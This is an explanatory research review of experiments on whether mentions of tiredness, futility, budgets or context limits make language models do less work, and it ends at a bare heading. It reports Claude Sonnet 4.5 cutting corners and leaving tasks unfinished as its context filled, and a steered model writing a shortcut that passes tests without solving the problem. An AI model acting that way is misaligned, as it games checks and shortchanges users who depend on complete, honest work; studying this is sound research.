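"There is no point in trying hard" is close to an instruction, since a cooperative assistant could take it as permission to do less. Someone who calls a task meaningless probably doesn't want 500 words on it either. The shorter answers may therefore show a model adapting to what the user seems to want, as it would if the user had asked for a quick reply. A model would be less likely to take a sentence about tiredness that way, so the result for futility may not apply to tiredness.

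Unlike many current models, none of the five models writes out long reasoning before it answers, so the study cannot show whether such sentences reduce reasoning. The study also capped answers at 1,000 tokens. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 761 tokens in the control condition, so the cap probably cut off many of its longer answers and made the measured effect on the length of its answers too small.

### Stress as a cue

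*StressPrompt* (2024), an earlier study by Shen, Zhao and colleagues, claimed that models respond to stress as people do. The researchers wrote 100 system prompts based on four psychological theories of stress, which cover things like heavy demands, lack of control and poor reward for effort. Twenty people rated how stressful each prompt was from 1 to 10, and the rounded average became its stress level. The researchers then tested seven open models on ten benchmarks with prompts from each level.

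They reported an inverted U, with the best results at moderate stress. That would match the Yerkes–Dodson law, a century-old idea in psychology that people perform best when they are neither too relaxed nor too agitated. The clearest example was Llama 3 8B:

| Benchmark and model (score, %) | Ordinary prompt | Stress level 1 | Level 5 | Level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Llama 3 8B | 35.1 | 27.5 | 56.0 | 53.0 |
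| BBH (varied reasoning tasks), Llama 3 8B | 40.1 | 34.0 | 42.1 | 40.2 |
| MMLU, Phi-3-mini | 70.3 | 69.8 | 70.0 | 70.1 |
| BBH, Phi-3-mini | 54.1 | 54.2 | 54.2 | 53.6 |

Llama 3 8B's MMLU scores jump between the low and middle levels and then stay between 52% and 56%, which is closer to a step than to an inverted U. Scores varied by several points between prompts of the same level, and with about ten prompts per level, the three-point drop from level 5 to level 10 is only about one standard error. The model's BBH scores do rise and then fall, by more than chance would easily produce. Scores for Phi-3-mini, a smaller model, barely changed on either test.

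The low scores are suspicious. MMLU questions have four options, so 27.5% is close to the 25% expected from guessing, and Llama 3 8B reached only 35% even when the system prompt simply called it a helpful assistant. Phi-3-mini got 70% in the same set-up. Something in the test was probably keeping Llama 3 8B from performing as well as it could, and some of the more stressful prompts happened to fix the problem. For example, they may have mentioned tasks and duties more often than the relaxed prompts did. Shen and colleagues also present a rise from 0.04% to 2.93% on a mathematics test as a benefit of moderate stress, but the model still failed 97% of the problems.

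The most useful result for the question of tiredness is that the same 100 prompts changed one model's score by almost 30 points and the other's by no more than a quarter of a point. A stated condition that has a large effect on one model may therefore have almost none on another.

### Playing a child or a weak student

Role-play can test whether a model is able to lower its performance at all. In *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* (2024), Milička, Marklová and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play children aged one to six in 1,296 conversations. In one of the two tasks, a classic from child psychology, a puppet called Maxi puts chocolate in a cupboard and leaves, and his mother moves it to a drawer. The child is then asked where Maxi will look when he comes back. The right answer is the cupboard, but three-year-olds often choose the drawer because they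 know the chocolate is there.

Answers were longer and more often right when the simulated child was older. GPT-4 could even stammer like a one-year-old ("Cup-cup! Choco!"), but it often answered too well for the age it was playing. On the chocolate task, a high share of its answers were right even when it played a one-year-old. In one run, the model played a two-year-old and correctly answered "Cupboard!", then added a note explaining why so young a child would get this wrong.

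One version of the prompt opened with about 100 lines of a real conversation between a parent and a child, without mentioning an age, and the model continued from there with the task. Its answers still varied with the age of the child in the transcript, although GPT-4 was again too accurate. Of everything in the study, this version is the closest to a cue, because nothing in the text asked for mistakes.

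Later studies found that models were much less able to hold back. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models questions from a medical licensing exam, an English reading test and the two parts of the SAT, the American college admission test. They told the models to answer as a weak student but gave little description of one, to see how the models would fill it in. Accuracy fell in 47 of the 84 combinations of model and exam and rose in 35, usually by about a percentage point or less. GPT-5 went from 92.4% to 91.4% on SAT mathematics and from 97.6% to 97.8% on reading and writing.

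Describing a child in the prompt did not lower models' scores in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026), which used 750 reading questions that 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 had worked on. The prompt asked for the answers of a typical 10- or 11-year-old and added that the student "may not always answer correctly". GPT-5.4 still got 97.4% right and Gemini 3.7 Flash 98.5%, compared with 68.7% for the pupils in the comparison group. Scores dropped closer to the pupils' when a model had to pick a limited number of statements from the text and answer from those alone, so that it lacked some of the information.

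A model that takes on a weaker persona may not keep it up. In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026), Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska examined 130 conversations in which teachers practiced on simulated pupils. Each pupil had a detailed profile of what it knew and what it misunderstood, for instance about subtraction. Human reviewers marked the pupils' lapses, and the most common kind was knowing too much, which made up 37%, 67% and 55% of the lapses in the three lessons.

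Xu and colleagues then recreated some of these lapses. When GPT-5.3, which had played the original pupils, was given only the teacher's last question, it slipped again in 62% of the subtraction cases. With the earlier conversation in its system prompt, it slipped in 90%. The choice of cases biases the comparison toward more slips in the second condition, because the researchers had picked cases in which the model had already failed with that conversation in view. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from none to high did not help it stay in character, and in the versions that included a conversation, it slipped slightly more often at high effort.

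These studies disagree about stronger models. Balog and Bakken found that more capable models were even less like children, while Xu and colleagues found that they generally followed the profile better. Differences in the prompts may explain this. A capable model can follow a profile that names the mistake, but when told only to be "a 5th-grade student", it has to work out which questions a child would miss. The chocolate task is a special case because psychologists have described the typical wrong answer many times, and those descriptions are probably in the models' training data.

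If that explanation is right, simply telling a model that it is tired should have little effect on which exam questions it gets right, because the statement doesn't indicate which questions a tired person would miss. A model can much more easily imitate a tired person's shorter answers and skipped checks. The tests with child and student personas, like most tests of tips and threats, mostly measured whether answers were correct, so they could have missed such changes.

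### Why role-play on request is not enough

When a user asks a model to play a three-year-old, "the drawer" is the right thing to write because the task calls for a wrong answer. Such results show that a model can produce weaker work than its best, but they don't show that it will do so when the user wants good work and the context merely mentions tiredness.

GPT-5.4 did not perform like a ten-year-old when asked to, but that does not prove that a passing remark would leave its work unchanged. A model might respond to the tone of a long context without being able to produce the same change on command. The transcripts of real children hint that this was true of the older models. Sandbagging is a separate matter because it also requires a reason to do badly.

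A test of tendency has to ask for good work in every condition and vary only the cue. These five sentences would separate most of the explanations above:

| Sentence in the system prompt | What it tests |
|---|---|
| "You are exhausted after a long shift." | A statement of tiredness |
| "You are well rested after a long holiday." | Any statement about the model's condition |
| "You are running in a data center in Oregon." | Any added sentence |
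| "There is no need to try hard on this." | Permission to do less |
| "Play an exhausted employee." | Role-play on request |

Half the runs would also include an explicit instruction to do the task completely and correctly. If "exhausted" shortens answers only when that instruction is missing, the model is probably treating the sentence as a hint about what the user wants. If answers are still shorter with the instruction, simulated fatigue becomes a more likely explanation. The researchers would need several wordings of each sentence, for the same reason that two dates were not enough to test for a December effect. They would also need tasks with a checklist of required parts, so that they could count omissions without relying on a judge.

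The data from Nahum and colleagues give an idea of the size. For GPT-4o, the change in length on a single task when the futility sentence was added had a standard deviation of about 174 tokens, on an average of 512. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3% difference, or about 15 tokens, an experiment needs a standard error 2.8 times smaller than that difference:

number of tasks = (2.8 × 174 / 15.4)² ≈ 1,000

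The existing set of 1,305 tasks would be large enough, even without the ones that no chatbot can do.

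## Do models ease off late in a long session or near a limit?

Anthropic and a company that built a coding agent on Claude Sonnet 4.5 both reported that the model, released in September 2025, tended to wrap up its work early when its context seemed to be running out. Later Claude models seem to do this less. In two experiments that gave a model a false budget, the quality of its work did not fall, but neither experiment tested the model late in a long job. Models can also do worse on long texts for reasons unrelated to any limit. On hard puzzles, they often continue long after a person would have given up.

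### Early wrap-up in Claude Sonnet 4.5

A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. Coding agents gradually fill it with files, commands and test results as they work through the many steps of a task. When Cognition rebuilt its coding agent, Devin, on Sonnet 4.5, it noticed that the model began to summarize its work unprompted and make quicker decisions as the window filled (Nolan, 2025, *‘I think you’re testing me’*). The model sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished even with plenty of space left. Cognition called this "context anxiety", which, like simulated fatigue, describes the output and not a feeling.

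Sonnet 4.5 can react to the limit because it tracks how much of its context window remains. In Cognition's experience, the model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and its wrong estimates were very precise.

To address this, Cognition turned on a test version with a million-token window but capped each session at 200,000 tokens. The shortcuts then stopped. This comes close to a controlled experiment, because only the apparent space grew. But it is a developer's observation without a published comparison of matched runs, and the version with the larger window may have differed in other ways.

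In its prompting advice, Anthropic also warns that Sonnet 4.5 may "naturally try to wrap up work" near its context limit. If an agent's software will save or summarize the context, Anthropic suggests saying so in the prompt. In a 2026 post on long-running agents, Anthropic reports that compaction was not enough for Sonnet 4.5. In compaction, the software replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a summary. The engineers instead had to clear the context window and start a fresh agent with notes from the previous one. Claude Opus 4.5 "largely removed that behavior", so they dropped the resets.

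### Later tests of context anxiety

The first systematic study, *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026), tested six models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one disk at a time. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves needed, from 3 for two disks to 4,095 for twelve. An AI judge searched the models' reasoning for remarks that the full answer would be too long to write out. It found them in 73% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures and 66% of DeepSeek R1's, but in 11% of Sonnet 4.5's and 5% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

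After adjustment for the model and the number of disks, accuracy was 15 percentage points lower when the reasoning contained such a remark. Igbinedion and colleagues blame poor estimates of length. Models overestimated the number of tokens in their answers by 24% in runs with a remark and underestimated it by 19% in other runs. But they gave these estimates when asked to count the tokens in a finished answer, so the estimates can't show why a model stopped. Part of the accuracy gap also arises by definition, because a model that declines to write out the moves gets the puzzle wrong.

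Some of the refusals were correct. By the study's figures, Claude models need about 25 tokens per move, so a 12-disk solution takes about 102,000 tokens, more than the 64,000-token output limit. The figure of 25 may be too high, since the study also reports that Sonnet 4.5 solved 2% of these puzzles. The 12-disk puzzles account for about 35% of Sonnet 3.7's failures. Even if all of those failures included a remark about length, about 59% of its other failures must have included one too, although those answers would have fit.

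So some models give up on answers they have room to write. But they were reacting to the length of the answer, not to a context nearly filled by earlier work. That may be why Sonnet 4.5, whose behavior prompted the term "context anxiety", rarely showed it on this test.

Training can weaken the habit. Igbinedion and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b on correct solutions whose reasoning contained no remarks about length. On five-disk puzzles, which were not in the training set, the rate of such remarks fell from 28% to 12%, and accuracy rose from 77% to 83%, or two more puzzles out of 30. A copy trained on all correct solutions, with or without the remarks, solved only 47%.

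*Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026) tested four current models as agents. Each model had a tool for summarizing parts of its own context, a display of how full the context was, and a warning when it approached the limit. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, Claude Opus 5.5 usually responded to the first warning by giving its answer, while GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro usually summarized and carried on. On document research with tight limits, Opus scored worse than it did when the software summarized automatically, so some of its answers probably came too soon. But the warning was true and the software enforced the limit, so this does not show that Opus misjudged how much space it had left.

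Devoto and colleagues use "context anxiety" for a different behavior, summarizing while plenty of space remains. They prompted the models to wait until the context was 85% full. Without that instruction, Opus typically made its first summary with 16% of a 128,000-token limit in use, and Kimi with 29%. At limits of 128,000 tokens and above, Kimi and DeepSeek then scored about 8 points lower than with automatic summaries, while GPT and Opus showed no comparable change. The document test has only 90 questions, so 8 points is about seven questions. Kimi's developer penalized overly long runs during training, which Devoto and colleagues think may have taught the model to save tokens it could have used.

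The severe form that Cognition described seems to have faded. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), a promotional interview, Cognition's head of research, Silas Alberti, says that Claude Fable 5 once worked for eight hours overnight and made real progress, while earlier models stayed on task for an hour at most. This is one customer's impression, and he does not mention context anxiety. No published test seems to have compared Sonnet 4.5 with its successors on the same long tasks.

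### What a false budget does

*Does Claude get desperate when it's running out of tokens?* tested whether Sonnet 4.5 eases off when it is falsely told that its budget is running out. Anthropic had previously reported that an internal signal for desperation becomes active when tokens run low. One prompt read, "You have approximately 500 tokens of budget remaining for this response. Be efficient," although the model had up to 8,000. In a task that asked for a plan and then code, the plan became 35% shorter relative to the code, but the answers to all five tasks were still correct.

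When the software stopped answers at 250 tokens without telling the model, the model wrote at its normal length, and the software cut off 82% of its answers. A limit can act as a cue only if the context mentions it or the model can estimate it. However, the test had at most ten runs per task in each condition, and the instruction "Be efficient" may account for the shorter plans.

*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment that avoided that wording. The researchers had qwen3-coder-30B, an open coding model, repair 136 short Python programs four times in each of five conditions. In the budget sentence, they told the model that the task had a total budget of 1,532 tokens, counting both input and output.

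| Added sentence | Limit of 1,532 tokens enforced? | Runs that fixed the program | Average tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| Budget | No | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| None | Yes | 53.5% | 630 |
| Unrelated | Yes | 60.7% | 602 |
| Budget | Yes | 57.9% | 609 |

Adding a sentence that stated an unenforced budget did no visible harm. The model fixed slightly more programs and used 8% fewer tokens. The whole saving can come from fewer runs reaching a hidden safety limit of 40,000 tokens, so it is not a sign of less effort. That limit stopped 136 runs without the sentence and 121 with it. Fifteen fewer such runs out of 544 would lower the average by roughly 1,000 tokens, more than the actual difference of 807.

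The three-point gain may not have come from the budget either. With the limit enforced, the unrelated sentence raised the success rate by 7.2 points, and the budget sentence did 2.8 points worse than the unrelated one (95% confidence interval −6.2 to +0.7). Nabi and colleagues tested the unrelated sentence only with the limit enforced, so the false budget has no matching control. The unrelated sentence was also not quite neutral, because it described the task as part of a batch of evaluations.

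The tasks were also short, with more than half of the runs succeeding within 1,532 tokens. The experiment therefore shows little about an agent that is hours into a job and whose input shows it is nearing the last tenth of its context window.

### Decline on long texts

A model's reasoning can also get worse late in a session simply because its context has grown long. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) calls this context rot. It can become serious well before the window is full, even if the model has no estimate of the space left.

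The fixes tried on Sonnet 4.5 suggest that context rot was not its only problem. Compaction shortens the context, which should reduce context rot, but Anthropic found that the model could still wrap up early. The shortcuts stopped when Cognition used a million-token window, which could not have fixed context rot because it did not shorten the context.

*Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* proposes a way to measure decline while a model is writing. Its Fatigue Index combines three signals, each scaled from 0 to 1:

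Fatigue Index = 0.40 × A + 0.25 × D + 0.35 × E

A rises as the model's attention to the start of the prompt falls. Attention weights determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. D is the distance between the model's current internal state and its state at the end of the prompt, as a share of a fixed maximum. E measures how far the entropy of the next-token prediction falls outside a normal range of 3.8 to 5.0. Entropy is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when the probability is spread over many tokens.

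Suppose a tenth of the attention goes to the start of the prompt, so A is 0.9. If the internal state has moved half the maximum distance, D is 0.5. An entropy of 1.9 is half the lower bound of 3.8, so E is also 0.5. The index is then 0.36 + 0.125 + 0.175 = 0.66. The proposed alarm switches on at 0.50 and off at 0.40.

In 27,405 texts by OPT-2.7B, a small and old open model, the index correlated with the share of repeated text at 0.82 to 0.86, depending on the dataset. Over the first 20 tokens, the correlation was only about 0.4, so the index is a weak early predictor of repetition. Some of the correlation is circular, because repetitive text is easy to predict and therefore has low entropy, which the index already counts. The attention signal has the largest weight in the index, but when the researchers used it alone to identify the most repetitive texts, its relationship with repetition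 was the opposite of what they expected.

"Fatigue" is also a strange name for what the index shows, since it rose most sharply within the first five tokens and no text was longer than 120 tokens. The researchers call the word "an intentional analogy" and say it doesn't imply any experience. They did not test whether the index predicts skipped steps, unfinished tasks or factual errors.

Longer real sessions have given mixed results. In the informal test of Sonnet 4.5, putting 150,000 tokens of irrelevant text before the task did not make answers less accurate. But after 15 prepared exchanges about coding, accuracy was only 10% on one of the five tasks, writing functions from a specification, and stayed at 100% on the other four. The model had started to write its test cases as prose instead of runnable code, perhaps because it copied the style of the earlier exchanges. Length alone can't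 explain this, because the irrelevant text was far longer.

### Urgency and elapsed time

Telling a model that the user is in a hurry can also shorten its answers. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* added sentences such as "I'm in a big hurry right now" to 2,017 questions and tested six open models. On average, answers became 10.6% shorter for everyday science questions, 8.4% for school mathematics and 5.5% for graduate-level science. Accuracy barely changed on the first two sets. On the third, the distilled DeepSeek model's accuracy rose from 33.8% to 38.0%.

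The models gave shorter answers without an obvious loss of quality, which is what a user in a hurry would want. The example sentence also includes a request for a quick answer, so shortening the answer is closer to following an instruction than to easing off.

Another experiment had models search for a hidden bomb on an eight-by-eight grid under a simulated time limit. Every token of reasoning used up time, for example five seconds per 500 tokens, and the models saw how many seconds were left at each step. Llama 3.3 70B and QwQ-32B wrote less per step as time ran down, but their output stayed steady in a version with no clock. Qwen2.5-72B, whose reasoning was short from the start, hardly changed. Some models can therefore adjust their effort to the time they are told is left, at least when reasoning explicitly uses up that time.

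Without a clock, models can judge elapsed time only roughly. In one study, models that saw two conversations correctly picked the response that had taken longer to write 67% to 92% of the time, mostly by comparing lengths. This ability might let a model treat a long conversation as a long working day. The study did not test that, and nobody seems to have published an experiment measuring a model's work after telling it that it had been working for six hours.

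### Persistence on problems that are too hard

Models often keep trying difficult problems that a tired person would tend to give up on. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave five open models puzzles that required combining three to eight numbers to reach a target. With an ordinary prompt, the models almost never said they couldn't solve a puzzle, however hard it was. Even when the prompt encouraged them to say so, they made more than 80% of the futile attempts on the hardest puzzles.

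In 57% to 68% of failures, the model gave an answer that looked plausible but contained an error, such as using a number twice. In another 30% to 40%, it kept proposing new combinations without detecting that it was making no progress, and one such attempt ended only when it hit a limit of 32,000 tokens. Qwen3-32B's attempts at puzzles it could not reliably solve used two to three times as many tokens as its refusals did.

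These results seem to conflict with the Tower of Hanoi study, where models stopped short of solving puzzles that they had room to solve. The difference is probably due to answer length. A number puzzle needs a one-line answer, however long the search takes, while the Tower of Hanoi needs hundreds or thousands of lines, and a model can predict that in advance. The models in these studies apparently stopped early when the answer was long, not when the thinking was hard, which doesn't closely resemble human tiredness.

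Persistence also depends on training. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores a refusal no higher than a wrong answer, so guessing is never worse than refusing. Guan and colleagues gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, and turned failed attempts into extra examples of refusing. The share of Qwen3-8B's failures that were wrong answers instead of refusals fell from 65.5% to 7.0%, while its accuracy rose slightly, from 59.7% to 61.0%. On Sudoku, which was not in the training, the share fell from 89% to 43%. How readily a model stops may therefore depend more on what its developer rewarded than on anything that happens during a session.

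### Claude's advice to go to sleep

In May 2026, Fortune reported that hundreds of people on Reddit had described Claude telling them to rest, in some cases several times in one conversation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session*). One user wrote that Claude often did this at about 8:30 in the morning and suggested continuing "in the morning".

Sam McAllister of Anthropic called the behavior a "character tic" on X and said the company hoped to fix it in future models, but did not give a cause. Jan Liphardt, a bioengineering professor at Stanford, suggested that Claude was repeating training text about people's need for sleep. Leo Derikiants, who runs an AI research lab, pointed to the system prompt or to a nearly full context window, which might lead Claude to use phrases that end a conversation. Some users suspected a wellbeing feature or an attempt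 to save computing power, but Quiroz-Gutierrez considers both unlikely.

The wrong times suggest that Claude was not reading a clock. It may have inferred a late hour from the length or tone of the conversation, which would fit Liphardt's explanation. If Derikiants is right about the context window, the advice should become more common as the window fills, and anyone with a large set of dated conversations could check that. The reports are evidence of an odd closing phrase, but they do not show that Claude did less work before or after telling someone to go to bed.

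### A test that holds the context length fixed

A decisive experiment would keep the real context the same and change only the stated remaining budget. Researchers could save a coding agent's session at 100,000 tokens, with about 10,000 tokens of work left, and continue it many times, telling the model in some runs that 500,000 tokens remain and in others that 30,000 remain. Both budgets are ample for the job, so a model that is only planning sensibly has no reason to do less when told that 30,000 remain.

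A third version would contain an unrelated line with a number in it, such as a log entry, and a fourth would contain nothing extra. A version that states a budget of 2,000 tokens would test whether the model responds to such a line at all. The researchers should repeat every version in a session that is already 20,000 tokens long, with the same work left to do.

| Cause of worse work | Lower stated budget, same real length | Longer real context, same stated budget |
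|---|---|---|
| The model reacts to the stated limit | Less work | No change |
| Context rot | No change | Worse work |
| Any added line changes the output | Same change as with the log entry | No change |

The main measure should be a checklist of required parts and tests, along with the tokens used. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in completed jobs from 70% to 65%, the experiment needs about

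2.8² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.05² ≈ 1,370

independent runs per version, or fewer if each saved session appears in every version.

Sonnet 4.5 would need a different set-up because it already tracks its remaining context, and a false statement in the prompt about how much is left would conflict with that count. Researchers could instead test Cognition's remedy in a controlled comparison by running the same saved sessions with the ordinary context window and the million-token one, stopping both at the same point.

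## Why would words about tiredness change what a model produces?

A cue about tiredness could change a model's work in at least three ways. The model may imitate the kind of author who writes in such a context, it may treat the cue as permission to do less, or the added words may disturb the output for reasons unrelated to their meaning (perturbation). The effects of dates look mostly like perturbation, while the shorter answers that follow a remark about pointless work could come from imitation or permission. Anthropic's research on Claude shows that internal signals for emotions can change how a model approaches a task, but no known study has tested the signals for tiredness in this way.

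### Imitating a careless author

Language models learn from text by millions of people, and they predict it better if they can tell what sort of person is writing. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argued that a model can infer properties of the likely author from the context, such as goals and beliefs, and that these inferences influence what it writes next. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) treats a similar idea mathematically. If every training document has a hidden theme, a model that predicts the documents well will behave as if it estimated the theme from the prompt and averaged over the possibilities. With types of author in place of themes, the probability of an answer is

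p(y | c) = Σ_z p(z | c) × p(y | c, z)

Here c is the context, y is the answer and z is a type of author. The term p(z | c) is the probability of that type of author in this context, and p(y | c, z) is the probability that such an author would write this answer. A December date could therefore shorten the average answer by making careless authors more likely, without changing what careful or careless authors write.

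Lynch's averages, 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December, can illustrate the size of the shift. Suppose that careful answers average 4,400 characters and careless ones 2,000. If the careless share is w, the average length is 4,400 − 2,400w, which gives

May: w = (4,400 − 4,298) / 2,400 ≈ 4%

December: w = (4,400 − 4,086) / 2,400 ≈ 13%

The odds of a careless answer rise from 0.044 to 0.151, a factor of about 3.4. This factor is a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the change of month points to a careless author. In the training text, the ratio of December dates to May dates would have to be 3.4 times as high in careless writing as in careful writing, which would be a surprisingly large difference.

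In this example, about 20 of the 477 May answers and 62 of the 477 December answers would be careless, and the rest would be as long as ever. This mix would by itself produce a standard deviation of about 670 characters. Lynch's p-value implies only about 630, so the two types of answer would have to be closer in length. Averages of 4,700 characters for careful answers and 3,700 for careless ones fit better. The careless share would then rise from 40% in May to 61% in December, with a likelihood ratio of 2.4. Lynch's summary gives only the averages, but a histogram could show whether a few December answers were very short or most were slightly shorter.

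### How far a cue can move the odds

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested a two-type version of this formula. They gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 examples of an assistant answering yes-or-no questions in character, for instance as a narcissist or as someone who believes that life has no meaning. They also steered the model, which means adding a direction to its internal activations to strengthen or weaken a concept. Their formula for the model's odds of answering in character is

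log odds = b + γN^(1−α) + a × m

where N is the number of examples and m is the strength of the steering. The researchers fitted the other four numbers to the data. The constant b sets the starting odds, γ and a set the strength of the two influences, and α makes each extra example count for less than the one before. On data that they had not used for fitting, the formula's predictions correlated with the model's behavior at 0.98.

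Because the terms add up, a cue shifts the log odds by the same amount wherever they start, but its effect on the share of careless answers depends on the starting share. A likelihood ratio of 3.4 raises a share of 50% to 77%, but it raises a share of 0.1% only to 0.3%. The examples in this experiment were also blatant, and the model received dozens of them. One remark about a late hour is much weaker evidence about an author, and Bigelow and colleagues did not test cues that weak.

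### Buggy code as a cue

Early evidence for imitation came from Codex, a 2021 OpenAI model for writing code. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) put three solved programming problems before each new one. The solutions were either all correct or each contained a subtle bug, such as starting a count at the wrong number. Codex wrote worse code for the same new problems after the buggy solutions, and the gap was wider for larger models.

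A wider gap in larger models is consistent with imitation, because larger models predict text better and so should be better at recognizing a careless programmer. The researchers also considered whether the bugs were so unusual that they confused the model. They thought this was unlikely because GitHub, the source of the training code, contains plenty of bad code and they had chosen common kinds of mistakes.

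*Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) tested four older models on finishing functions that someone else had started. When the opening lines contained a potential bug, the share of working functions fell from 41–55% to 0.5–3%. The paper suggests that the models overlooked the small change and continued with common patterns from their training data. If so, they didn't take the bug as a sign of a careless author.

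Models can also write bugs without such a cue. In *Model See, Model Do?* (2026), code models reproduced known bugs much more often than the corresponding fixes, even though their training data contained more fixes overall. The tendency was strongest where the training data contained only the buggy version. Models have therefore learned careless code that a cue could bring out, but how often they write it does not simply match how often it appears in their training data.

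A mention of tiredness is a less direct cue than any of these. A buggy example shows the model what careless work looks like, while the word "exhausted" affects the code only if the model has learned that exhausted people write worse code.

### Reading the cue as permission

A model could take a remark about a late hour as a hint that the user wants a short reply, just as it could take the sentence that calls effort pointless as a hint that the user wants less.

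Models can internally represent what a user wants without acting on it. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) studied messages from people who wanted either recognition or an evaluation, for example when sharing a finished project. A simple classifier could identify the sender's intent from the internal activations of all six models tested, but three of the models did not act on it by default. So a model whose work stays the same after a user mentions the late hour may still have represented what the remark implied.

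A request for complete and careful work should remove an effect that comes only from permission. It could also hide an effect that comes from imitation, because the request is itself evidence about what kind of author is writing. Suppose the request cuts the odds of a careless answer to a tenth. In the example with averages of 4,400 and 2,000 characters, the careless share would then be 0.4% in May and 1.5% in December, and the difference in average length would shrink from 212 characters to 25. The standard error in Lynch's experiment was about 41 characters, so an experiment of that size would probably miss the difference. If an effect remained despite the request, that would still be evidence that permission isn't the whole explanation.

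An experiment with Codex is a weak test of this. In some runs, the researchers added a comment telling it to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs. The comment helped a little, but Codex still wrote worse code after buggy code than after clean code, as we would expect if it was imitating what came before. However, Codex was trained to continue code, not to follow requests, so it may have made little use of the comment.

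### Small changes that spread

A cue about tiredness can change an answer by perturbation alone, even if the cue has no link to effort. One different token near the start can change the rest of the answer, as happens with rounding errors on a busy server. Suppose that an edit to the prompt gives each token in the answer an independent 0.5% chance of changing. A 200-token answer would then stay identical 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer less than 1% of the time.

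Changing the date has about this effect on the text. Zahran and colleagues compared answers for pairs of dates between 2024 and 2026. At least one character differed in 38% of answers from Mistral's model and 81% from gpt-oss-20b, but far fewer answers switched between right and wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the date changed some of the opening words of Llama 3.1 8B's step-by-step reasoning, and these differences then led to different reasoning and different final answers.

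Perturbation and imitation can also work together. The model's own words become part of its context, so if a random change makes the first few lines of an answer look careless, the model becomes more likely to write the rest as a careless author would.

### Comparing the predictions

The explanations make different predictions about experiments that researchers could run on any model.

| Experiment | Imitation | Permission | Perturbation |
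|---|---|---|---|
| Same cue in many models | Mostly the same direction | Mostly the same direction | Direction depends on the model |
| Unrelated edit, such as a different city | Little effect | Little effect | Similar effect |
| Cue plus a request for full effort | Smaller effect | No effect | Scatter remains |
| User is tired, instead of the model | Weaker effect | Equal or stronger effect | Similar scatter |

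The last row depends on whose tiredness the context describes. In a chat, the model writes the assistant's side of the conversation, but a user's complaint about being tired is evidence about the user. If imitation is the cause, "You are exhausted" in the system prompt should therefore have more effect than the user's complaint. The complaint could have more effect if the cause is permission, because a tired person may not want to read a long answer.

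The results for dates fit the perturbation column best. A given date moved two models' scores to the same side of their averages about as often as expected by chance, and the dates with the largest effects differed between models. Zahran and colleagues also tried January 1 of 1970 and of 2000, which a computer with a faulty clock might report. Both are New Year's Day, when most people do little work, yet accuracy rose or fell by up to 6 points, depending on the model and the test.

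The sentences about futility and meaninglessness do not fit that column, because they shortened the answers of all five models that Nahum and colleagues tested. The researchers never combined these sentences with a request for full effort, so their study cannot show whether the shorter answers came from imitation or permission.

If models reproduced a specific human pattern, that would be better evidence of imitation than if they only changed in the same direction as people. Nahum and colleagues report a possible example. In every model except Llama 3.1 8B, threatening a loss of money raised motivation, effort and performance more than offering a reward did, much as people tend to weigh losses more heavily than gains. But the average mark over all five models was slightly lower with the loss than with the reward, so the pattern is not very robust.

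### Emotion vectors in Claude

If a cue works through its meaning, something inside the model should represent that meaning and affect the model's work. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for such representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, for a total of 205,200 stories.

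As a model reads, each layer produces a long list of numbers for each token, called its activations. The researchers averaged the activations over each story from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be clear. They then averaged over all the stories for one emotion and subtracted the average for all emotions. This gave them an emotion vector, a direction in the space of activations, from which they removed the main patterns that also appeared in emotionally neutral conversations.

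The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user mentioned taking Tylenol, the "afraid" vector became more active as the stated dose rose. The vectors can also change what the model chooses. Sonnet 4.5 picked between pairs of 64 activities, and the researchers used its choices to calculate an Elo rating for each activity, as in chess. Steering with "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, which means the model would pick it about 77% of the time over one that had been equally popular. Steering with "hostile" lowered the rating by 303 points on average, which would reduce that share to about 15%.

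The results most closely related to effort come from coding tasks whose requirements could not be met without cheating. The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior* describes a task that required the model to add up lists of numbers within an impossible time limit. The "desperate" vector became more active as attempts failed. The model then wrote a shortcut that relied on a mathematical property shared by all the test cases, so it passed them but did not solve the general problem. Stronger steering toward "desperate" raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%, and steering toward "calm" lowered it.

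Cheating is not quite the same as putting in less effort, since finding a trick can take more work than giving up. Desperation is also an agitated state, unlike tiredness, so these results do not show what a vector for tiredness would do.

The rise in "desperate" when tokens run low doesn't necessarily make the model stop early. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about emotions* describes an example in which Claude noticed that it had used much of its token budget and reasoned, "I need to be efficient. Let me continue with the remaining tasks."

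### Why steering is not enough

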